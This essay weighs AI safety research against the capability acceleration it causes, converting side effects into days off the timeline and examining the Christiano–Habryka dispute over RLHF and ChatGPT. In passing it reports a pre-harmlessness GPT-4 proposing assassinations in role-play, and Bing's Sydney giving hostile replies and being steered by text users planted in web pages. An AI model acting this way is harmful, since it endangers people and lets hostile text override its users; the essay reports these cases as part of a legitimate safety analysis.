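# Converting capability acceleration into lost time for safety work

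## What is being weighed, and in what units

Some research that aims to make artificial intelligence safer also makes it more capable, so it may bring forward the date when AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. People who do or fund such research disagree about how to weigh the safety gained against the time lost. One method is to estimate how many days or months the work takes off the time remaining, assign a value to that lost time, and subtract that value from the safety gained. Most of the reasoning behind this method comes from forum posts and comment threads that AI safety researchers wrote in 2022 and 2023.

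The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, defends that work on safety grounds in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). But RLHF also improves products. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that developers have used it both to make models decline harmful requests and to make them write better summaries. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with one round of RLHF for helpfulness and a later round for harmlessness. A tester who used the model between the two rounds found that it readily tried to satisfy any request, and in one role-play it proposed assassinating named leaders of the AI field.

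Suppose a safety team has a training method of this kind. It would make models less likely to do harm, and customers would also pay more for them, which would help finance the next, stronger model. Is the work worth doing?

### The terms

Capabilities are what an AI system can do. Guest and colleagues count a system as more capable if it performs better on some set of tasks, or equally well on average across a wider set. Safety research aims to lower the chance that such systems cause a catastrophe, through accident or misuse. Much of it concerns alignment, which is how far a system acts as its developer intended. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) also includes robustness against attacks and unusual situations, monitoring for hidden or dangerous behaviour, and work on risks in the wider social system around AI.

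A capabilities externality is an advance in capabilities that safety-motivated work causes as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the idea with three models, starting from a baseline, Model A. Model B beats A on a safety metric and matches it on general capabilities. Model C beats A on both, and its capability gain over A is the externality.

Guest and colleagues describe several ways such a side effect can speed up AI progress. A more useful model earns its developer money for the next one, and may help engineers build it. An insight can also transfer directly. One group that extended the length of text a model can handle said that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, inspired its design. Researchers may win safety funding for what is mainly capabilities work. Warnings about how powerful AI could become may also persuade someone to build it.

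The timeline is the time remaining until AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Hobbhahn and Räuker loosely define acceleration as anything that speeds up development and so shortens the timeline. How much a piece of work shortens it depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the work. If a safety team publishes a training trick in March that a commercial laboratory would have found in June, the trick arrives three months early. The date of dangerous AI probably moves by much less, because one trick is a small part of what such a system needs. People disagree about how reassuring this is. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, treats as dangerous the argument that pushing capabilities matters little when others would soon do the same.

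The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002), before these disputes began. He argued that societies should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, delaying harmful ones and speeding up protective ones. This advice is hard to apply when a single piece of research speeds up both kinds.

### Ratio or difference

Weighing capabilities against safety makes sense only if the two differ. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called them "almost the same thing" in a January 2023 interview, arguing that progress on each had helped the other. A forum post, *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, excerpted the interview. In the discussion that followed, Christiano objected that what matters is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability. Weak systems were never going to kill everyone,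 Christiano argued, so reaching strong ones sooner does nothing to reduce that danger. Christiano granted that smarter systems make fewer blunders, such as crashing a car, but considered blunders a minor part of the potential harm.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued with Christiano in the same discussion about which decision rule to use. Hendrycks and Mazeika had already proposed one in the 2022 paper. More intelligence can make a model safer or more dangerous, so when a gain on a safety metric comes with a gain in capability, the overall effect is unclear. They therefore ask researchers to report both effects and to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities or, more cautiously, to avoid general capability gains altogether.

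In the 2023 discussion, Hendrycks applied to these two versions a distinction from moral philosophy between what makes an action right and the procedure a person should follow in deciding. The ratio is the standard of rightness, but the working rule should be to keep externalities to a minimum, because researchers are uncertain about their own effects, have reasons to flatter their own projects, and work under heavy commercial pressure to make models stronger. A rule for a large field has to work under these conditions, and almost any project could pass a rule that allowed researchers to advance capabilities whenever they expected safety to benefit.

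Some safety problems may only show up in stronger models. Hendrycks and Mazeika respond that plenty of neglected and tractable problems can be studied without stronger models, and that the rest of the field will build those models anyway.

Hendrycks also uses "general capabilities" more narrowly than critics of the ratio tend to assume. The term covers broadly useful abilities such as reasoning, planning, prediction and efficient learning, but not everything that makes a product more valuable. For example, a model that resists malicious inputs may sell better, but in image recognition the methods for achieving this tend to lower accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of general ability there. Such work therefore has no capabilities externality on Hendrycks's definition. Hendrycks divides truthfulness into accuracy, which is a capability, and two safety goals, calibration (confidence that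 matches the odds of being right) and honesty (reporting what the model internally represents). A careful researcher can work on calibration and honesty without working on accuracy.

Another advantage of the narrow definition is that it is measurable. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend testing a method on both its safety goal and a stand-in for general capability, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. They plot image models by accuracy and by how well they detect anomalies, meaning inputs unlike anything in training. More accurate models generally detect anomalies better, but some methods raise detection well above that trend with little change in accuracy.

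Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of measurement to language models in *Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks co-authored. They combined scores on twelve capability benchmarks into a single number for each of 26 chat models, which captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that number. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers suit human preferences and which many people counted as a measure of alignment, had a correlation of 78.7% with general capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability, which strengthens Hendrycks's case for measuring instead of arguing.

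These correlations are of limited use here because they show only that stronger models score better on many safety tests. They don't measure how much a given piece of safety research strengthened any model, let alone how far it moved a date.

Christiano objected that the ratio ignores size, and argued that a project producing one unit of safety and no capabilities is worse than a project producing ten units of safety and one of capabilities, where a unit of either takes similar labour to uncover. Below, the first is the clean project and the second is the mixed project. A project's value is closer to its safety progress minus X times its acceleration of the timeline, where X is some trade-off rate.

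| Project | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio | Value if X = 1 | Value if X = 9 | Value if X = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 | −2 |

The clean project has the better ratio however little it achieves, since any positive benefit divided by zero side effects beats every finite ratio. Subtraction favors the mixed project when X is below 9, so the two rules disagree in that range. Above 9 both favor the clean project, and above 10 the mixed project does net harm. The better choice therefore depends on X, which the ratio leaves out. Christiano's example does not settle the matter by itself.

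Christiano also objected to the narrow definition of capabilities. He argued that unreliability and confident falsehoods are major obstacles to selling AI products, so robustness and honesty research that works in practice will make AI more valuable, regardless of its effect on ImageNet scores. Hendrycks accepted that safety has commercial value but thought it affected timelines far less than direct capabilities work does. He added that a standard strict enough to forbid such research would also forbid talking publicly about catastrophic risk, since that attracts investment too. This reply is reasonable, but by excusing an effect because it is small, Hendrycks accepts Christiano's approach of comparing magnitudes.

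The ratio is still useful for a single yes-or-no decision, because subtraction approves a project exactly when its ratio of safety to acceleration exceeds the trade-off rate. A ratio above one is not enough by itself. In *a note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares rejects the common defence that a project is good on net because it advances alignment more than capabilities, and thinks most such projects do more harm than good. In the terms used here, Soares gives lost time a high weight.

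Ranking projects by ratio also makes sense if society can tolerate only a limited amount of acceleration, because it would then want the most safety for each lost day. If researchers' labour is scarce instead, ranking by ratio will waste it, because the ratio ignores how much each project achieves. Guest and colleagues advise governments and foundations to favour a high ratio of risk reduction to usefulness, but they allow for this. A funder that spends heavily will run out of projects with the highest ratios, and its next best option may have a fairly low one.

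### A common unit

Subtraction requires both quantities to be in the same unit. Subtracting two points of ImageNet accuracy from five points of anomaly detection gives no meaningful result, and neither does subtracting a rise in revenue from a reduction in deceptive answers. Using a ratio hides this problem because any two measures will produce a number, but that number changes with the choice of benchmark.

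Time can serve as the common unit. Let S be the safety value of a project in months of safety progress, where one month is what the whole safety research field achieves in a month at its current pace. Let Δt be the timeline shortening, in months. Let C be the exchange rate: how many months of safety progress it takes to make up for one month of shortening. Then

**net value = S − C × Δt**

and the result is in months of safety progress. Take a project with invented figures: it adds half a month of safety progress and brings dangerous AI forward by a tenth of a month, or three days. If C is 2, the cost is 0.2 months and the project comes out 0.3 months ahead. If C is 10, the cost is a full month and the same project loses half a month. Its break-even shortening, the point at which harm equals safety value, is S divided by C, so about a week in the first case and a day and a half in the second.

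C differs from Christiano's X because Christiano counted in units of labour. Suppose one unit of labour produces s months of safety progress when a team uses it for safety, and shortens timelines by t months when a team uses it for capabilities. Then X equals C × t/s. The safety field is far smaller than the rest of AI research, so the same labour should make up a much larger share of a month's safety progress than of a month's AI progress. If t were a tenth of s, C would have to exceed 90 before the clean project in the table beat the mixed one. The result in Christiano's example therefore depends a good deal on the difference in size between the two fields.

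The formula accounts for only one kind of side effect. Guest and colleagues describe others, including a false sense of security and the chance that a well-aligned system serves a malicious owner. Harms like these have to be deducted from S before the formula's subtraction, because entering only the benefits under S overstates the net value of the work.

That leaves three things to estimate. Estimating S means judging how far a result advances the whole field. This also depends on the counterfactual, because a finding that another safety group would have reached by autumn is worth only the head start. Δt measures the shift in the date of dangerous AI, so a method that puts a popular product on sale a year early might move that date by a few days, or by much more if the product sets off a race. C depends on what safety researchers would have done with the lost month. It equals 1 if they would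 have produced exactly what the field produces in a month today. It is higher if the lost month would have come late, when there might be more researchers, with more dangerous models to study. It is also higher if the problem needs serial time, which is calendar time that extra people cannot replace because each step must wait for the one before.

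## How many days a contribution takes off the timeline

Nobody can observe when dangerous AI would have arrived without a given piece of research. To estimate how much the research shortened the timeline, people start from something they can measure, such as the number of researchers, efficiency gains or a lead over rivals, and convert it into time.

### A share of the field's effort

If the number of people working on AI capabilities rises by 10%, progress will speed up by less than 10%, because the newcomers partly duplicate others' work and have to share the same computers. Economists call this duplication, or crowding, the stepping-on-toes effect. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that without it, ten people could achieve in one month what one person achieves in ten months, which is unrealistic.

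Growth models usually express crowding as an exponent on research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, an exponent below 1 means that doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Take an exponent of 0.3 on the number of researchers:

**pace of progress ∝ (number of researchers)^0.3**

Increasing the number of researchers by 10% then multiplies the pace by 1.1^0.3, or 1.029, a gain of about 3%. Christiano also guessed in the 2023 discussion with Hendrycks that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up that work by perhaps 3%, given crowding and the importance of computing power (compute).

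For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an exponent of 3/4, so 10% more researchers would give 7% more speed. AI research relies more on expensive equipment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up around a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight in research equals its share of spending, as in that paper's model, and the exponent of 3/4 applies to research effort as a whole, then the exponent on researchers alone is around a quarter, and 10% more of them would give 2.4% more speed.

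A labour exponent of 0.3 is towards the high end of other estimates. The model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, raises labour and compute each to a power. Its ranges imply a labour exponent between about 0.1 and 0.35, so 10% more researchers would add between 1% and 3.4% to the pace. The model's author calls these inputs educated guesses.

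Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports guesses from five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a far more extreme case, in which thirty digital copies replace each employee and each copy thinks thirty times as fast. That makes 900 times the research labour. The researchers guessed that progress might go between 2 and 20 times faster, with compute for experiments as the main bottleneck. An exponent of 0.1 gives the lower figure and 0.44 the higher, which weakly supports 0.3. Much of the increase in labour came from faster thinking, which doesn't cause duplication as extra colleagues do, so these answers could overstate the exponent for small additions. But a shortage of compute should hurt much more at 900 times the labour than at 1.1 times, so they could also understate it.

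Nobody has settled how far labour can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted two versions of an economic model to data on four leading AI companies and got opposite answers. If researchers can do little without more compute for experiments, an additional researcher adds very little.

A 3% faster pace shortens the timeline by about 11 days if it lasts for a year, and by three and a half months if it lasts through a ten-year timeline. If 10,000 people work on frontier capabilities, an equal share of a year's progress is 53 minutes each. But if the pace scales with the number of researchers to the power of 0.3, adding one researcher for a year brings the date forward by only 16 minutes.

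Safety researchers aren't trying to speed anything up, so their effect should be smaller still. Christiano guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Compared with the 3% for direct work, this implies that an hour of safety work advances capabilities less than a third as much as an hour of capabilities work. Over ten years, a 1% speedup from the whole safety field would come to about five weeks.

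Another participant in that discussion doubted that safety researchers are so ordinary, since some of the most valuable ideas in AI seemed to come from them. Christiano answered that clever ideas had mattered less than a willingness to spend money on bigger models. To the extent that people concerned with safety had sped up AI, Christiano thought it was mostly through OpenAI's training of GPT-3, which was a deliberate push on capabilities. If this is right, a headcount gives a tolerable estimate of side effects but would badly understate the influence of people who set out to scale models up.

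### Turning an efficiency gain into days

An estimate based on headcount is the same for every project of the same size. A team that already has a result can make a better estimate by measuring how much the result improves efficiency. Efficiency is higher when a developer needs less compute to train a model to a given level of capability. It has risen roughly exponentially, so any gain can be converted into the time the field would have taken to improve by the same amount.

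If efficiency doubles every d months, then after t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). A contribution that raises efficiency by a fraction g multiplies it by 1 + g at once. The field would have reached that level after a time Δt for which 2^(Δt/d) = 1 + g. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

**Δt = doubling time × log2(1 + gain)**

A 5% gain is log2(1.05), or about 0.07, of a doubling. With a doubling time of six months, or 183 days, the gain is worth about 13 days.

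The six-month doubling time comes from Eth and Davidson, who took the midpoint between about eight months for the efficiency of training and about four for the efficiency of running a finished model. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that efficiency grows roughly 3.5 times a year, including improvements that developers make after the main training run. METR assumes 5 times a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives its author's best guess as 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. At 10 times a year, efficiency doubles every 3.6 months, so a 5% gain takes about 8 days off the timeline instead of 13.

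| Efficiency growth per year | Doubling time | 5% gain, counting efficiency only | 5% gain, if compute also grows 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 26 days | 8 days |
| 3.5× | 6.6 months | 14 days | 6 days |
| 4× | 6 months | 13 days | 6 days |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 11 days | 6 days |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 8 days | 5 days |
| 50× | 2.1 months | 5 days | 3 days |

The last column allows for the growth of compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If dangerous AI requires a certain amount of effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by efficiency, then growth in either one brings it closer, and the field takes less time to gain 5%. Including compute also narrows the range of answers from 5 to 26 days to 3 to 8 days, so the disagreement about efficiency matters less.

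The same correction lowers the headcount estimates. With efficiency growing tenfold a year and compute fivefold, efficiency accounts for just under 60% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Researchers who speed up only efficiency growth by 3% therefore speed up the growth of effective compute by less than 2%.

The person who made the tenfold guess has little confidence in any of these growth rates. Few models have both a known training cost and a score on a benchmark that stayed useful for long, and the error bars on the published estimates for the main training run range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Past doubling times may also be too long to use now, because Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of recent acceleration in three of four capability metrics.

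The gain is easy to overstate. If a step uses a fifth of the training compute, a trick that saves 5% on that step saves only 1% overall. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which individual improvements made after the main training run often matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, but only in particular domains. With a six-month doubling time, the formula would convert a fivefold gain into 14 months, but that estimate would be sensible only if the gain extended to everything a dangerous system must be able to do.

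Gains can also change with scale. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times the compute. A safety team that tests a method on a small model could therefore greatly underestimate its effect on a large one. The team could also overestimate the effect if the method stops helping as models grow.

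Those experiments come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Most of the rest comes from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. These shares depend on a long extrapolation from small experiments, but if they are roughly right, almost no contribution is close to the average. The average is a fair estimate for a project that hasn't started, since nobody knows in advance which project will produce a gain as large as the transformer's. Once a team has its result, it should use the gain it measured instead of the average.

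### How soon others would have found it

The figure of 8 days for a 5% gain assumes that nobody else would have found the same trick, but usually somebody would have. Suppose a safety team publishes the trick six months before a commercial laboratory would have discovered it. After six months, the field would have had the trick anyway, so the 5% advantage is gone. Unless dangerous AI arrives before then, the only lasting effect is whatever the rest of the field did with the trick in the meantime.

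A contribution saves time partly by freeing the people who would have searched for it to work on something else. If the search would have occupied 1% of the field's researchers for six months, the remaining problems get about 1% more labour over that period. With an exponent of 0.3 on labour, that speeds up work on them by 0.3% and saves about 13 hours.

Experiments may also need less compute. If every experiment in the field needed 5% less, and the pace of progress rose with compute to the power 0.6 (METR's ranges imply 0.5 to 0.9), the field would move 3% faster for half a year and gain another 5 days. This estimate is generous, because few tricks apply to every experiment. Even so, the six-month head start takes less than a week off the timeline.

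The trick shortens the timeline only a little because it doesn't make the chips, the data or the other discoveries arrive much sooner. But if everything else were ready and the trick were the last missing piece, finding it six months early would take the full six months off.

The length of the head start is the hardest part to estimate. Conjecture gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. According to its essay, a small group around the text adventure game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread, and that delay drastically slowed progress. One commenter replied that people inside the laboratories had discussed the idea many times, that it caught on when models became good enough to benefit, and that the delay had almost no effect on timelines. The two accounts differ over whether anyone could have made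 much use of the idea earlier. One of Forethought's interviewees said that some techniques work only in larger models, which makes the commenter's account plausible but doesn't prove it for chain of thought.

How quickly rivals catch up is some evidence of how much time a contribution saves. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, using less training compute. But DeepSeek already knew that such a model was possible, and a rival can probably follow a published success faster than it could have made the discovery alone.

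Conjecture warns against assuming that others would soon have found a result just because it looks obvious to the team that found it. Few researchers work at the frontier, and before ChatGPT they faced little market pressure to find every easy improvement. Conjecture adds that if every alignment researcher excused small accelerations this way, they would add up. Judging each team separately can therefore understate their combined effect. Suppose three safety teams would have found the same trick within a month of one another, and a commercial laboratory would have needed another year. Each team can truthfully call its own effect negligible, but together they brought the trick forward by about a year. Christiano avoids this error by counting the safety field as a single group.

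### A jump and a change of pace

An efficiency trick moves the field forward once but doesn't change its pace afterwards. If that pace is steady, the trick shortens the timeline by 8 days whether two years remain or twenty. Other contributions speed the field up for as long as their effects last, for instance by attracting researchers or investors who would otherwise have stayed away. A lasting 1% increase in pace takes 7 days off a two-year timeline and 36 days off a ten-year one.

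A temporary increase in pace has the same final effect as a one-time jump. If the field runs 3% faster for a year and then returns to its old pace, it remains 11 days ahead. An estimator therefore has to judge how long the effect will last to choose between the two calculations. That is especially hard for work that both improves a model and helps to sell it, which is one reason people still argue about human feedback training.

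### The dispute over compounding

In its 2023 essay, Conjecture argues that small early gains grow into large later ones. It describes progress as an S-curve, which looks exponential until the current line of research runs out, and claims that raising the curve even slightly early on can bring catastrophe significantly closer. A graph shows two rising curves, and the higher one reaches the first lethal AI system much sooner.

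Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied in the comments that if capabilities grow exponentially, compounding adds nothing to the estimate, and that the timeline shortens by however long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress now.

Suppose a capability score starts at 100 and doubles every six months, and a 5% jump raises it to 105. The raised curve then reaches every level 13 days before the original. This horizontal gap between the curves, which measures time, stays constant while the vertical gap grows. Five years later, the original curve has reached 102,400 and the raised one 107,520, so the vertical gap has grown from 5 points to 5,120, which makes the effect look as though it has multiplied even though the time difference is the same.

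The supposedly small jump in the graph was also large. Shah estimated that it equalled the progress the whole field would make in a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. Another commenter read the jump as roughly doubling the height of the curve all at once. The commenter explained that a jump that brings AI forward from fifteen years away to ten contains five years of the field's progress.

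Conjecture answered that the graph was only an aid to intuition, and that people often can't tell at the time how large their effect is. The second point may be true, and it is a reason to doubt estimates of the initial jump. But it doesn't show that a jump of known size takes more time off an exponential curve than Shah's rule allows.

Another commenter thought Conjecture's claim that a given percentage gain takes more time off the timeline if it comes early might still hold under hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Eth and Davidson give an example in which AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. The first doubling takes 2 months, the next 1.5 and the one after that 1.125, and the total never exceeds 8 months no matter how many follow. Skipping the first doubling would save 2 months, while skipping the third would save only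 1.125, so Conjecture's claim would be right in this case.

Shah's rule still holds in that case. In any model where the pace of progress depends only on how far the field has got, a jump brings everything afterwards forward by the time the skipped progress would have taken. Under hyperbolic growth, early progress is slower, so skipping it saves more time than skipping later progress. Skipping early progress saves less time when the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the research workforce. In Eth and Davidson's example of this, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so skipping the first saves the least time.

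According to Cunningham and colleagues, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that progress speeds itself up, if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the rate at which efficiency improves by more than 1%. This holds human labour and compute fixed and counts the help that better AI gives to research. At exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and below 1% the growth rate falls. They roughly calculated in September 2026 that each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to meet this condition. They put the recent effect at about 9%, though it has been increasing. Hyperbolic growth therefore doesn't describe the recent past well, but it could describe future progress.

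A jump can take off more time than Shah's rule gives only if something besides the field's own position affects the pace. For example, a chip shortage could slow progress, so the field would need longer to make the same gain. A 5% improvement worth 8 days when efficiency grows tenfold a year would be worth 26 days if growth had fallen to twofold by the end.

Investment is a more likely route, and Conjecture turned to it in the comments. If a discovery attracts $2 billion that then grows by 20% a year, the total after ten years would be about $12.4 billion. Shah asked why the discovery should be worth the same amount now as later, and why anyone should measure the effect in dollars. The appropriate comparison is with the same discovery made a year later, which would leave $10.3 billion at the same date. The difference is one year's growth, so the early investment keeps its one-year lead without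 extending it.

The claim would hold if the early discovery brought in investment that would otherwise never have come, and if that investment kept the whole field moving faster. This kind of feedback does exist, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that better models already earn AI companies money for more chips and data. But this is an argument about a lasting change of pace. Applying it to a piece of safety research would require showing how much additional money the research attracted, which can't be worked out from the shape of the growth curve.

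Growing research effort, by contrast, shrinks a lead over time. In METR's model, labour doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold every year until 2029. With exponents of 0.3 and 0.6, the field's research output slightly more than doubles each year, so the field can make up the same advantage in less than half the time it would have needed a year earlier. An 8-day lead would shrink to less than a day after three years. This calculation leaves out the model's main feedback, in which better AI automates more of the research, which would preserve some of the lead. It also omits the separate argument that faster progress now leaves fewer easy improvements for later.

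Past technologies could show whether leads last. A commenter on the essay from AI Impacts, a project that studies technological change, described preliminary, unpublished work on this question. The project compared two simple accounts of progress. In one, progress follows a trend that depends only on time, so a large advance is luck and doesn't affect when later milestones arrive. In the other, advances of random size occur at random times and accumulate, so a large advance permanently brings later milestones forward.

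In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later percentage rate of progress, which fits the second account and a constant lead. The commenter stressed that the dataset was small and probably incomplete, that nobody had done rigorous statistics on it, and that most of the trends were close to exponential, so an S-curve near its bend might behave differently. The description of the result is also puzzling. It says there was no evidence that the size of an advance was independent of the time since the previous one, which is not the same as finding that earlier advances make no difference. The commenter's best guess was a third account, in which the field gradually uses up a limited stock of advances, but the project had not tested it because the trends in its data weren't slowing down.

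## A disputed case: human feedback training and ChatGPT

In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments, and the two went on to estimate how many weeks ChatGPT's launch had taken off the timeline.

The standard recipe for RLHF comes from InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate good answers written by contractors. They then trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict people's preferences, and used its predictions to train the language model further through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

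Christiano took up this work because people can often judge what an AI system does even when they can't write down a formula for what they want. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might go wrong. Christiano expected the simple version to fail once systems did things people couldn't evaluate, and wanted to get it working so that researchers could study and fix those failures.

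In a footnote added long after the post, Christiano made a "wild" guess that his own part in RLHF and early language model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 may have sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and taken a few days off the timeline. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is 3.3 days and 0.5% of four years is about a week.

In the headcount calculation above, which assumes a field of 10,000 people, an ordinary extra researcher saves about 47 minutes over three years. Christiano's guess is about a hundred times that. The gap would be narrower in a smaller field, because each person would matter more. Christiano also guessed that he was among the top 100 people accelerating AI, but not the top 10.

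### From ten billion dollars to weeks

Habryka instead estimated the effect of ChatGPT as a product. Habryka argued that it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that this had as much effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reports an estimated 100 million users by January and a $10 billion deal between OpenAI and Microsoft. Habryka's figure did not refer to that deal, since Habryka thought most of the money would come from Google's internal budget and the wider industry.

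Christiano called the estimate unreasonable and asked what the total investment was. Habryka guessed between $200 billion and $500 billion for 2023, with about $100 billion in new companies and the rest inside organisations such as Google and Microsoft. On that broad definition, $10 billion is an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was happy to accept.

Christiano then guessed that a 2–5% rise in total investment would shorten the timeline by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only one year. Christiano gave no formula, but said the answer depended on factors such as diminishing returns and how fast investment was already growing. Assuming that the pace of progress rises with the square root of investment gives similar numbers for a short-lived rise. An extra 2–5% would shorten the timeline by 4 to 9 days if it lasted one year and by 7 to 18 days if it lasted two. If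 it lasted ten years, it would shorten the timeline by 5 to 13 weeks, so Christiano must have expected either a short-lived rise or much steeper diminishing returns.

Money was only part of the launch's effect. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, the total delay would have been one to four weeks.

Habryka thought the new money would do more harm than the average dollar because more of it would go directly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Habryka guessed a multiplier of 3 to 5, which turns Christiano's one to two weeks into 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka then raised this to 8 to 16 weeks by including a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse, and by assuming that extra investment now leads to more later. After the user figures came out, Habryka raised the estimate of ChatGPT's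 impact by 50%, which would make it 12 to 24 weeks if the increase applies to the timeline.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Added investment | 2–5%, on a broad definition | $10 billion, or 2–5% |
| Shortening from the money alone | 1–2 weeks, or under 1 if it lasts one year | 3–10 weeks, using the multiplier |
| Shortening from the whole launch | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks, before the 50% increase |
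| Share of the launch's effect due to RLHF | small | at least half |

The multiplier partly corrects for the broad definition of investment. Another commenter thought $200–500 billion was far too high, calculating that if four big companies each spent $50 billion, each would need about 55,000 people on AI, out of a total workforce of around 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies together, which would make $10 billion a 20% increase. Multiplying Habryka's 2–5% by 3 to 5 gives 6–25%. A narrow definition without a multiplier therefore gives a similar result to a broad definition with one, and using both the narrow definition and the multiplier would count the same correction twice.

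The larger disagreement is in the last row of the table. The midpoints of the two estimates for the launch differ by a factor of about five. Attributing half of Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks to RLHF gives 4 to 8 weeks. If RLHF accounts for, as an illustration, a tenth of Christiano's one to four weeks, that gives one to three days, and the midpoints for RLHF differ by a factor of more than twenty.

### Whether supervised training would have served

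Habryka argued for a large share on the grounds that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a great deal, and that ChatGPT spread because it was a conversational assistant anyone could easily try, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. Christiano also thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted this because good training dialogues are laborious to produce and supervised training gives developers less control over what a model says, including whether it is offensive.

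A comparison of two OpenAI models comes close to testing this. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on the model's own answers that people had given top marks. It trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on 21 language-understanding datasets. They performed similarly on most tasks, but text-davinci-003 was worse at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF makes answers more human-like without directly improving performance.

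This supports Christiano on capabilities, but people don't choose a chatbot for how well it classifies sentiment. When Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to compare answers, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's to those of its supervised baseline about 73% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the 73% probably overstates what RLHF added, because the supervised baseline learned only from human-written demonstrations. A developer without reinforcement learning could also have used people's ratings, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002.

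Users in the thread disagreed too. One found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and thought ChatGPT was clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another, who worked with OpenAI's models most days, saw the big improvement between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, and a much less clear one between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

A second possible test was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also called Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. One participant cited a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, using the next best method. If that was right, the participant argued, RLHF was what made a chatbot good enough to sell. Someone else replied that Microsoft had just done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's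 LaMDA did not, though neither used RLHF. Sydney also read web pages, where users planted text to steer it. Bing is weak evidence either way, because it differed from the other models in several respects and outsiders could only guess how it was trained.

One commenter guessed that RLHF does little to improve good answers and more to prevent bad ones. That would fit the flat benchmark scores and Bing's troubles, and whether a large company is willing to launch may well depend on preventing bad answers.

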